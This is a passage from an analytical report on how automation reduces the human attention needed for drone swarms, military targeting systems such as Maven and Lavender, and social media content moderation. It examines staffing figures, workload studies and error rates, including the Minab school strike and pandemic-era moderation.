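The other way to save attention was to give each operator more aircraft. In 2012 most unmanned vehicles still needed at least two people each, one to operate the machine and one to look at its data or protect the operator. In tests by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one person had controlled four combat drones, but only when nothing went wrong. The Defense Science Board warned against comparing such an operator to an air traffic controller, who can handle many flights because each has its own pilot to deal with an emergency. A drone operator has to notice a fault and take over an aircraft in an unknown state while the others fly unsupervised.

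A 2007 study predicted that one person could reliably control no more than five vehicles, even if the vehicles' autonomy were perfect. One person can now do this with 100, according to *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026), a commentary by Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank. Software has improved greatly since 2007, but the operator's job has changed too.

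In a November 2021 test for DARPA's OFFSET programme, held at a mock town on an army base in Kentucky, one team had a single "swarm commander" direct small drones and ground robots through a virtual reality headset. The commander typically gave orders such as "survey the outside of this building" instead of steering the robots. The software then chose suitable robots, planned their routes and replaced drones whose batteries were low. Because each order covered a whole group, adding a drone to the group took very little of the commander's time.

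Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the strain on the two people who took turns as commander. Sensors recorded their heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise around them, and an algorithm turned the readings into a workload score. Only 3.2% of 12,181 scores counted as overload, and the commanders completed their missions. The researchers concluded that one person can supervise 100 robots of different kinds.

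That answer may not hold for typical soldiers, because both commanders had worked on the project since 2017. On the main test days the swarm had 81 to 93 real vehicles, and simulated ones took it past 100. The two commanders worked together on the largest swarm, which had 140 real vehicles. More seriously, the researchers could not track the commanders' eyes inside the headset, so for visual workload they used an average from a model of a different task. That average can't show moments when a commander had too much to look at, which seems the most likely kind of overload in this job.

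The swarm also needed many people besides its commander. Team members set up the vehicles, monitored safety and changed batteries, which lasted 10 to 20 minutes. Eighty drones in continuous flight would need four to eight battery changes a minute. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), by another OFFSET team, describes five roles: a commander who set the mission, an operator who controlled the swarm, an engineer who monitored its health, a field officer and field support staff. As with the Predator, automation had reduced the work of steering much more than the work of the ground crew.

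Assigning many machines to one person is easier to accept when the machines are cheap. The OFFSET vehicles cost between about $750 and $3,900 each, so a commander could afford to lose a few to neglect. An Air Force pilot cannot neglect a Reaper in the same way. The same software might allow one person to supervise a hundred small drones but only a handful of large ones, because owners set different standards of acceptable performance for the two.

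Drone losses add to an operator's difficulty because they change the size of a swarm without warning. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of up to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Accuracy fell when a clip had at least eight more drones than the one before, while changes of two or four made little difference. The researchers acknowledge that software could do this task, and a real operator would spend more time assigning work and handling surprises. They consider it impractical to define a universal limit on swarm size, because the limit depends on the task and the controls.

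These methods could be very useful outside the military if they work there. Julie Adams, who led the OFFSET workload study, told Oregon State University that delivery drones make business sense only if one person can be responsible for very large numbers of them. The university also mentions firefighting and disaster response, where people can die if there are too few pilots.

### The pilot limit in Ukraine

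Most of the cheap attack drones in Ukraine need their own pilot, who steers the drone to its target while watching its camera feed through goggles. RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms* (2026), a guest commentary by Richard Drake, calls human attention the limiting factor and reports that training a pilot takes three to four weeks. Makers must update their drones every six to twelve weeks to keep up with enemy countermeasures, and pilots may need new training each time.

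Tollast points out that each pilot relies on drivers, bomb makers, engineers and specialists in communications and electronic warfare. An army that gave every pilot five drones would still have to transport, arm and repair all five.

Pilots are less clearly the binding constraint here than they were for the US Air Force. An attack drone is usually destroyed when it hits something, but its pilot can soon launch another. A shortage of pilots therefore limits the number of drones attacking at once more than the number used in a month, which also depends on production, jamming and weather. Pilots matter most when a target moves or hides. Long-range drones can fly to fixed coordinates, so Russia already launches hundreds at a time without a pilot for each.

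Both Ukraine and Russia have worked hard to reduce the number of drone pilots they need. The Ukrainian company Swarmer makes software that lets a reconnaissance drone find a route and bomber drones decide among themselves when to strike. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* describes this as the first known routine use of swarming in combat, though on a small scale. A mission takes a planner, an operator and a navigator, according to DroneXL (2025), and Ukrainian officers had tested the system with up to 25 drones. With 25 drones, there are about eight for each person, but with only three or four, the software would hardly reduce the number of people needed. In early missions, the drones exchanged so much data that they overloaded their network.

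Russian developers have tried a simpler method. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, cites a Russian industry source's claim that pilots can switch between several attack drones, flying one while the others cruise. In terms of fan-out, cruising lengthens the time a drone can be left alone, but the final approach takes as much attention as before.

In 2026, control of several drones by one person was advancing mostly in particular tasks. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* reported that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit, had one pilot lead a raid by five bombers to save manpower. RBC-Ukraine's *One operator, multiple drones* (2026) described several companies' work on groups of interceptors, which shoot down other drones. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Developing AI-Driven Drone Swarms to Counter Russian Shaheds* adds that control of several interceptors by one person was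 closer to deployment than interceptors that coordinate attacks among themselves.

Forecasts of drone swarms ran well ahead of their use in Ukraine. dev.ua's *Swarms of hundreds of drones, controlled by a single operator* quotes a Ukrainian lawmaker who thought such swarms might reach the front in 2026. Tollast found that same year that armies had not used swarms "on any meaningful scale" in Ukraine. A Ukrainian colonel told Janes, a defence publisher, that Russian forces struggled to attack a distant area with more than ten piloted drones at once. Swarmer aims to replace all drone operators, but nobody interviewed or reviewed for *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) would predict when the necessary breakthrough would come.

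Swarmer says a person still approves its drones' strikes. Approving each one becomes harder as the number of drones grows, because a swarm is most useful when it reaches many targets at once. With 25 drones, an operator who no longer has to fly them could still have to make 25 decisions within a minute or two.

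## Choosing military targets with fewer people

Before approving a strike, people have to find a possible target, identify it, locate it precisely, check that an attack would be lawful, rank it against other targets and assign a weapon. The approval comes last and is often the quickest decision. After the strike, they examine the damage. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American staff did most of this by hand, and spent much of their time moving information between computer systems that could not exchange it.

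Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to get through its unwatched drone video, has grown into an attempt to speed up the whole targeting sequence. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir replaced it. The main product is now the Maven Smart System, an interactive map that combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and that number may have quadrupled since.

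The table shows how the software and its users divide the work. It draws mainly on CSIS and on *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

| Step | What the software does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Draws boxes around possible targets in video and satellite images | Confirm or reject the labels |
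| Identify and locate | Puts all the sources on one map | Judge what the object is |
| Check lawfulness | Shows friendly forces and civilians in the area | Decide whether law and orders permit a strike |
| Rank | Suggests targets to consider | Choose among them |
| Assign a weapon | Compares aircraft and weapons by time, distance and fuel | Select one |
| Approve | Passes the request up the chain of command | Approve or refuse |
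| Assess the damage | Displays video and stores reports | Judge the result |

Much of the time saved is clerical. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time getting hold of data and 3% analysing it. His figures are from memory, and RAND's Navy analysts put the split at 80 to 20. But if Cukor is roughly right, software that only fetched data could multiply an analyst's output thirtyfold without shortening the time spent on judgment.

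CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without making it less rigorous. This is plausible for fetching data but much less certain for confirming labels and approving strikes, where the time saved may be time people used to spend thinking.

### How much labour Maven saves

The most quoted measure comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system. Probasco reports that the corps matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a cell widely considered the most efficient in US history. The corps had about 20 people in its cell, while the 2003 cell drew on more than 2,000.

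This ratio of 100 to 1 is poorly supported. Probasco gives no source for either headcount and does not define the performance that the corps matched. The corps fired at practice targets, which were not hidden among civilians. The two counts may also cover different people, since some of the 2,000 presumably supported the 2003 cell from elsewhere, while the 20 were only those in the cell itself. The count of 20 also excludes the engineers at the 21 or more companies that worked on the software. CSIS repeats the comparison without adding evidence. The real saving could be much smaller than a hundredfold and still be very large.

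The other common figure comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report by Katrina Manson, in which one targeting officer estimated being able to sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. This is weaker evidence because "as many as" describes a good hour, the officer was not reporting a timed test, and the estimate doesn't cover how many decisions were right.

At 80 an hour, or 45 seconds each, signing off on 1,000 targets would take roughly 12.5 person-hours. At the old rate of 30 an hour it would take about 33, which three officers could manage in one long day. Sign-off was therefore never the main limit on the number of strikes. If the 2003 cell needed anything like 2,000 people, nearly all their time must have gone into the earlier steps.

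Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. At that rate, a cell of 20 people could spend 72 seconds of human time in total on each decision, from confirming the first detection to approving the strike.

Whether 72 seconds is enough depends on how often the software is wrong. Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data from 2024 cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather, Maven identified fewer than 30% correctly. If a system like that had supplied 80 targets in an hour with no one checking them first, about 32 would have been wrong, and the officer would have had 45 seconds to check each target. According to CSIS, the software has improved greatly since then.

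### The campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before the system existed.

The tenfold claim is hard to reconcile with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By the US Air Force's count, coalition aircraft hit nearly 20,000 aim points in about a month, or some 660 a day. An aim point is smaller than a target, since one base can contain dozens. Most of those hit in 2003 were also struck to support ground troops. Even so, the US military could strike on a large scale without Maven when it had enough staff and aircraft. Maven more clearly reduces the number of people needed for each target.

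The pace of US strikes in Iran fell after the first day. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that US forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, the twelfth day, or about 410 a day after the first day. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported from congressional testimony that the total passed 13,000 by the end of the campaign. In that testimony, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said his forces had met their objectives in under 40 days, which implies roughly 270 targets a day over the last four weeks.

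If slow target selection had been limiting the campaign, the pace of strikes should have stayed level or risen as staff got used to the software. The fall suggests that something else became the limit, such as a dwindling supply of known fixed targets, missiles or rested aircrews, or that commanders wanted fewer strikes.

Another explanation is that the opening day may have used up work that people had done years earlier. Some of its targets were what the military calls deliberate targets, which staff choose in advance. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a list that Central Command has kept for decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. People review the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If this explanation is right, the later, lower figures would be closer to the rate at which Maven's users can find and check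 new targets.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites reports that Anthropic's model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. In *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, the Substack writer dolos thinks the software may have pulled its recommendations from a database of targets that people had already validated, and both accounts could be true.

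A military can store target files for a war and, with Maven, use thousands of them within days. The files go out of date in storage, so someone has to check them again.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. There is no final count of the dead. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, while The Decoder gives an estimate of 120 children.

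The site had once been part of the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that satellite images show separate entrances added between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area by 2017. US records still listed the building as military. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a military investigation had provisionally blamed outdated targeting data, and that officials thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), a legal analysis, traces the error to an old target code from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

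A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the missile was aimed at the school, not at the base, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, a finding the White House rejects.

In 2019 an analyst recorded the building's change of use in a digital intelligence tool, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises. But the tool had no link to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people entering updates by hand. Staff reviewed the building several times but never corrected the entry, so the analyst's work, which would have saved the school, went unused.

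Commanders also had a more recent warning, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Unnamed sources told Cohen that senior commanders bypassed notices that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the notices appeared inside the platform that staff use to develop targets. If this is right, the commanders chose to skip a human check after the software had flagged the need for one.

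None of these accounts blames AI for the error. Central Command has had the findings of an independent inquiry since April, but the Pentagon had not published them by late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Maven's role, if any, therefore remains unresolved. Cohen's sources say the military also never ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a strike like this. A US official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace that review.

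The cost of analysts' time can't explain why the check wasn't done. If an analyst needed an hour to compare each target with recent images and a public map, a thousand targets would take 1,000 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 125 people. The Tomahawk missiles that US destroyers fired that day cost around two million dollars each, so even an hour of a well-paid analyst's time would have added a tiny fraction of a percent to the cost of a strike.

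Trained people were harder to find than money. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the founding director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017 he could barely find people for the work. Those who remained also had a growing workload. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* relays a Washington Post report that staff had added hundreds of sites to potential target lists in the weeks before the attack. Still, Shanahan saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

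Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. Software can compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel, and an internet search would have turned up the school. Some targeting specialists want software to automatically compare targets with services like Google Maps and send any mismatches to a person. This is a good use of AI, because it would let a military check every target again on the day of a strike. But the check would produce another warning, and commanders in this case reportedly had warnings already.

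Slow, manual targeting has led to similar disasters. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA proposed the wrong building and the military's databases showed the embassy at its old address. The CIA's director said it was the only target the agency proposed in the whole campaign, so having few targets to check evidently did not guarantee that they were checked carefully.

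### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known account of hurried approval comes from Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. It described Lavender, a system that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

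Abraham opened with *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book published under the name "Brigadier General Y.S.", whom +972 identified as the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. The author complained of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving new targets, and saw the shortage of human attention as a limit on a military and a problem to solve.

At its peak, Lavender marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. Reviewing the whole list at that speed would take about 206 person-hours, or one eight-hour shift for 26 people.

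The officers said that the military had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. At the same error rate, the full list would have 3,700 people wrongly marked. By this account the officers' review was nominal, because checking only a target's sex can catch a woman on the list but not a man whom the software has wrongly linked to Hamas.

The Israeli military denied this, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders can't check either account directly. The six officers were anonymous and mostly described the first weeks of the war, so their evidence may not apply to every unit or to later months. The military's rule that analysts must examine each target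 doesn't show how long they spent on it.

If the officers are right, a staff shortage does not explain why the checks were so short. Five minutes on each name would have taken about 3,100 hours, or a month's work for 13 people, whom the Israeli military could surely have found. Longer checks would have required it to strike more slowly at first or bring in more officers, and somebody decided that neither was worth it.

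### Software, rules or bombs

Critics of these systems argue that faster selection leads to more strikes. In earlier wars in Gaza, the Israeli air force had repeatedly run out of targets. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said that the military used to produce 50 targets a year there, and that a newer system, Habsora, had produced 100 in a single day. Habsora marks buildings rather than people. One of Abraham's sources said Lavender's targets never ran out, because tens of thousands more were always waiting.

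A case from Syria shows how an extra detection can lead to an extra strike. In October 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that American staff had missed. The ground commander called in a strike that killed two men and tore the arm off a third, a labourer named Barakat who said they were on their way home from work. Shabibi (2026) describes the strike in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* and argues that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

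Without Maven, that strike would probably not have happened. A single case can't show that this was typical, and the same kind of detection could save soldiers from a real attack. A rise in civilian deaths after a military adopts AI wouldn't prove that the AI caused it either, because wars and rules of engagement change at the same time.

The opposing view is that people set the scale and only used the software to reach it. Several legal and technical experts made this argument in interviews for +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, a follow-up to Abraham's investigation. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch agreed that the technology was problematic, but said of how Israel used it, "those are human decisions". Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, argued that AI gives militaries a rationale for violence they already wanted.

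The order of events in Gaza supports them. Before the war, according to Abraham's sources, officers could mark only senior militant commanders to be killed at home, and only after a long check of the evidence. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the military extended this to militants of any rank, and it turned to Lavender because nobody could identify so many people by hand. Israeli commanders decided how high a rating made someone a target, which determined how long the list was. They also decided to allow up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

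Guided bombs were expensive and in short supply, so the military used unguided ones on junior suspects, whom one officer quoted by +972 Magazine called "garbage targets". The shortage made the strikes less precise but doesn't seem to have reduced their number much. Kochavi said that the military attacked only half of the targets that Habsora produced, so something did limit strikes on that list.

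American policy also changed before the war with Iran. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force, broadened the target categories and in 2025 ended a programme to reduce civilian harm. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed.

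The argument that policy drove the scale is convincing about who is responsible, but the software could still have mattered. Suppose an analyst needed a full working day to identify one junior militant by hand. A hundred analysts would have needed about a year to get through 37,000 people. The military could not have carried out an order to bomb all of them at home within weeks unless it gave up on identifying them. In that case, Lavender made the order feasible. If the manual work took only an hour per person, the same hundred analysts could have finished in under seven weeks, and the software would have mattered far less. The published accounts describe the old process as long but don't specify its length.

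In the Iran campaign, Maven probably affected staffing and the speed of the opening strikes more than the total number of targets struck, because the United States had a large stock of targets before the war and had managed hundreds of strikes a day in 2003.

Military leaders mostly answer concerns about speed by promising that a person will approve each strike. Cooper said in a statement that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (Newswav). David Deptula, the general who had warned about drowning in drone data, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the process and AI that controls it. Rules on autonomous weapons are based on much the same distinction. But witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough as the time to intervene shrinks (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans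 can authenticate, critics warn*). An officer technically makes the final decision even with only 20 seconds to consider each name.

The number of people assigned to look for civilians is also a policy choice. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm has shrunk from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). In a 40-day campaign against 13,000 targets, one person working 12 hours a day would have just over two minutes for each target, and ten people would have 22. Nine salaries are a negligible expense in such a war, so the cost of attention is a poor explanation for the cut.

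## Content moderation with and without moderators

A military can have people study each of 13,000 targets, but social media companies have too many posts for that. People put hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in a single quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If reviewers spent ten seconds on each of 200 billion posts, Meta would need more than a million of them working full time that quarter. It has about 40,000 people in all its safety and security work. People have therefore always reviewed only a tiny share of posts, and companies have had to choose which ones.

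### The path of one post

Suppose someone in Riga posts a veiled threat against a neighbour on Facebook, in Latvian. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which the EU's law on online platforms requires the company to publish, describes what happens before any person spends time on the post. Software checks whether the account is posting at the speed of a bot and whether the post matches something Meta has already banned. A classifier then estimates how likely the post is to break a rule. Depending on that estimate, the software removes the post, shows it to fewer people, leaves it alone or sends it to a queue for human review.

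A veiled threat from one neighbour to another will often get past the classifier, because only someone who knows them both would recognise it. If the threatened neighbour reports the post, it can still join the queue for human review. Software ranks the queue by how severe the likely violation is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule, so a threat that thirty people have seen may wait behind a viral video.

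A reviewer who reaches the post decides whether it breaks a rule and, if so, labels which one. The labels later help train the classifier. If the reviewer removes the post, its author can complain, and Meta looks at it again. If Meta stands by its decision, the author can go to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which took 65 days on average to issue a decision, according to its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026).

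In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million posts in the EU, 81% of them automatically, without human review. The automated share varies greatly depending on the rule being enforced.

| Rule broken | Posts removed | Removed automatically | Complaints that restored the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 27% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 55% |
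| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 17% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 12% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 16% |

Human reviewers spend most of their time on bullying, threats and hate, where the meaning of a post depends on who is talking to whom. People whose posts are removed also win a smaller share of their appeals in these categories than they do over nudity, which software handles almost alone. This may be because a person who checks a post before it is removed prevents some mistakes. Reviewers may also be less willing to overrule a colleague than a machine, and judging bullying is more a matter of opinion than judging nudity.

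Software also makes decisions that no company would pay a person to make. In the same six months, it stopped 893,650 Facebook posts in the EU from earning their authors money, with no manual decisions. Each restriction is worth very little to Meta, so it makes sense only if it costs almost nothing.

### Who gets a reviewer

A reviewer usually sees a post only if a user reports it or software selects it. Reported posts get attention fairly quickly on the largest platforms. TikTok reviewed 88.7% of user-flagged content within 24 hours, according to Social Media Today's account of TikTok's first report under the EU's hate speech code. But first reviews aren't always careful. In six months, Facebook received 1.9 million complaints from people in the EU who had reported a post and been told it was fine. It then removed the post in about 10% of these cases.

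Small languages get very few reviewers. The table combines Meta's figures for mid-2025 with those for TikTok and YouTube in late 2024, which come from INACH's *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*. INACH is a network of organisations that monitor online hate.

| Language | Meta | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 635 | 532 | 250 |
| Polish | 135 | 146 | 230 |
| Slovak | 69 | 33 | 11 |
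| Latvian | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| Estonian | 3 | 17 | 10 |

Meta had three reviewers for Latvian, one for Maltese and none for Irish. Facebook has 1.1 million users in Latvia, or about 370,000 for each Latvian-language reviewer, compared with about 58,000 users in Germany and Austria for each German-language reviewer. These reviewers also cover Instagram, so their actual workloads are heavier. Three people can't cover every hour of the week, so a threat in Latvian may arrive when nobody on duty can read it. Meta also has about 4,600 reviewers for content that can be judged without knowing the language, such as nudity, but they can't assess a written threat.

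TikTok found 22 Latvian-speaking moderators, so a shortage of speakers doesn't explain Meta's staffing. TikTok also nearly tripled its Estonian team within months, from the six moderators Euronews (2024) reported for the first half of 2024. A dozen more Latvian reviewers would cost Meta well under a million euros a year at ordinary Latvian wages. Meta could afford them but evidently doesn't think what they would catch is worth the money.

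Coverage is worse on smaller platforms. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*, a comparison of six companies, estimates that 16 million EU users of X had no moderator for their national language. It also found that X had about as many moderators for Bulgarian as for Italian, although Italian posts were 78 times as common. YouTube did better, with more moderators relative to content in most EU languages than in English. A small language can therefore have many moderators relative to its content and still have none on duty at certain hours.

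Meta's figures don't show more mistakes in languages with few reviewers. Facebook later restored 23.1% of what it had automatically removed in Italian, which has 343 reviewers, but only 6.4% in Estonian and 6.3% in Irish, which has no reviewers. These rates count only mistakes that somebody found and corrected. A low rate may mean that the software works well in Estonian, or that hardly anyone was there to notice its mistakes.

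### Spring 2020

In March 2020, YouTube and Facebook sent reviewers home because of the pandemic but kept their moderation software running. The following months are the closest thing to an experiment on what the reviewers contributed.

With fewer reviewers working during the pandemic, YouTube let software remove videos that nobody had checked. Its *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that this meant taking down more innocent videos, but that removing only what the remaining reviewers had time to check would have left more harmful ones up. Removals rose from 5.6 million in the first quarter to 11.4 million in the second, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. (Some reports give 6.1 million for the first quarter, but YouTube says that removals more than doubled.) Removals more than tripled in violent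 extremism and child safety, where the company accepted the most errors.

Appeals rose from 165,941 in the first quarter to 325,439 in the second, MyJoyOnline reported. The share of appealed videos that YouTube reinstated rose from 25% to 50%, which means reinstatements rose from about 41,000 to 163,000. These known mistakes doubled as a share of all removals, from 0.7% to 1.4%.

The true number of mistakes was probably much higher. YouTube says that in a normal quarter its reviewers clear millions of videos that software has flagged. Many of the 5.8 million extra removals may have been videos of this kind, yet reinstatements rose by only about 120,000. Fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal. Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, said that more than half of the removed videos had never been viewed and over 80% had fewer than ten views, according to The Verge's *YouTube brings back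 more human moderators after AI systems over-censor* (2020). Mohan reasonably offered this as evidence of how fast the machines worked, but it is also a reason why few people would have complained about a mistake.

The number of pieces of content that Facebook and Instagram acted on rose in some cases and fell in others. The table gives the figures, which come from Facebook's reports and from Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020).

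| Content | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 | Jul–Sep 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury (Instagram) | 1.3 million | 0.28 million | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and exploitation (Instagram) | 1.0 million | 0.48 million | 1.0 million |
| Violent and graphic content (Facebook) | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |
| Hate speech (Facebook) | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

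In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, Facebook vice president Rosen (2020) attributed the falls in enforcement on Instagram to the missing reviewers. The company relies heavily on people to judge posts about suicide and to help its software find copies of those they remove. Action on such posts fell by almost 80% in one quarter and recovered in the next as reviewers returned. This is among the clearest evidence for the cost of attention, although the reviewers were absent because of COVID-19 rather than their wages.

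Facebook's own figure for suicide and self-injury also fell, from 1.7 million to 911,000, but this is weaker evidence because the figure had already dropped from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019, mostly before any moderators went home.

Better software increased Facebook's removals of hate speech. Rosen attributed the increase to detection in more languages, and removals stayed high after reviewers came back. Nobody knows how many were mistakes, because Facebook processed almost no appeals that spring. Without any appeal, it restored 533,000 posts that it had removed as terrorism, while acting on 8.7 million in that category.

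The same loss of staff cut enforcement by four fifths in one place and doubled it in another. Where a company still needed people to judge content, it could remove only as much as its staff could review. YouTube removed that limit within weeks by deciding it could do without human judgement, accepting wrongly removed videos instead of paying people to review them.

Neither company kept relying so heavily on software, and unreliable software was a large part of why moderators still had jobs in 2020. YouTube had found it could remove twice as many videos with a fraction of the staff, but it began bringing more reviewers back by September 2020, and Mohan acknowledged that the machines were less precise than people (Tubefilter, 2020). *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020) still described reduced capacity, with people assigned first to the most sensitive content.

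### Fewer moderators at TikTok and Meta

By 2026 companies were cutting moderators by choice. In October 2024 TikTok reported that it had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of that year. In the first half of 2026 it had 3,738, or 41% fewer, according to Social Media Today (2026). The decline may have levelled off, since the latest figure is 64 higher than the previous one. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review.

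The other 5.9% comes to roughly six million removals, or about 13 per moderator per working day. Moderators also review complaints and posts that turn out to be acceptable.

The total of 104 million is not comparable with the 27.8 million removals that TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports for the first half of 2025, because TikTok began to count comments in the second half, as Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* (2026) points out. The difference therefore does not show that the software's workload nearly quadrupled.

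TikTok's accuracy figures don't show whether the company waited for its software to improve before it cut staff, because it kept changing how it defined accuracy. In September 2023 accuracy was about 94%, which TikTok (2023) defined as the share of appealed videos and ads that it did not reinstate. In the next report accuracy was 98.6%, but TikTok had redefined it as the share of all decisions that stood, so the figure could have risen even if the software had stayed the same.

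Meta announced in March 2026 that it would rely less on outside firms for moderation over the next few years. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools are built on large language models and names Accenture as one of the firms that supply reviewers. Older classifiers mostly learn a category from thousands of labelled examples, while a language model can also apply a written rule to a post. This should help with bullying and threats, which have taken up much of reviewers' time.

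Meta says its new AI systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did in early tests, according to TechCrunch's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems*, though this result covers only one category. People will still make the highest-stakes decisions, such as those on appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police, according to EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale*. Waymo uses its remote agents in much the same way.

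### Counting the mistakes

In the second half of 2025 TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU. Software handled 93.8% of them, and TikTok said that 97.6% of its automated decisions were "confirmed as correct", in a statement quoted by Social Media Today. The arithmetic is short:

112 million × 0.938 × 0.024 ≈ 2.5 million

Automated moderation removed 105 million posts in six months, and 2.5 million of those removals were doubtful, or nearly 14,000 a day. A team working by hand with the same error rate would make far fewer mistakes in total because it could not remove that many posts.

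Users appealed 165 million moderation decisions in the first two years of the Digital Services Act (DSA), and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). That rate is much higher than TikTok's 2.4%, but it covers only appealed decisions, so it doesn't show that 30% of all moderation is mistaken or that TikTok's figure is false.

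The two rates have different denominators. Suppose 24 of 1,000 automated removals are wrong, and half of the people affected by those errors complain, along with 3% of the people whose posts were correctly removed. The platform then receives about 41 complaints, 12 of them justified. If it judges every complaint correctly, it reverses 29% of appealed decisions, although only 2.4% of all its decisions were wrong. The 12 wrong removals that nobody appealed remain in place. The Commission's figure also covers all platforms, and it includes human decisions and account suspensions as well as automated decisions about posts.

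Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports that TikTok decided 15.4 million complaints in the second half of 2025 and reversed 46.2% of the decisions. That makes about 7.1 million reversals, nearly three times the 2.5 million doubtful removals, so TikTok's two counts can't cover the same decisions.

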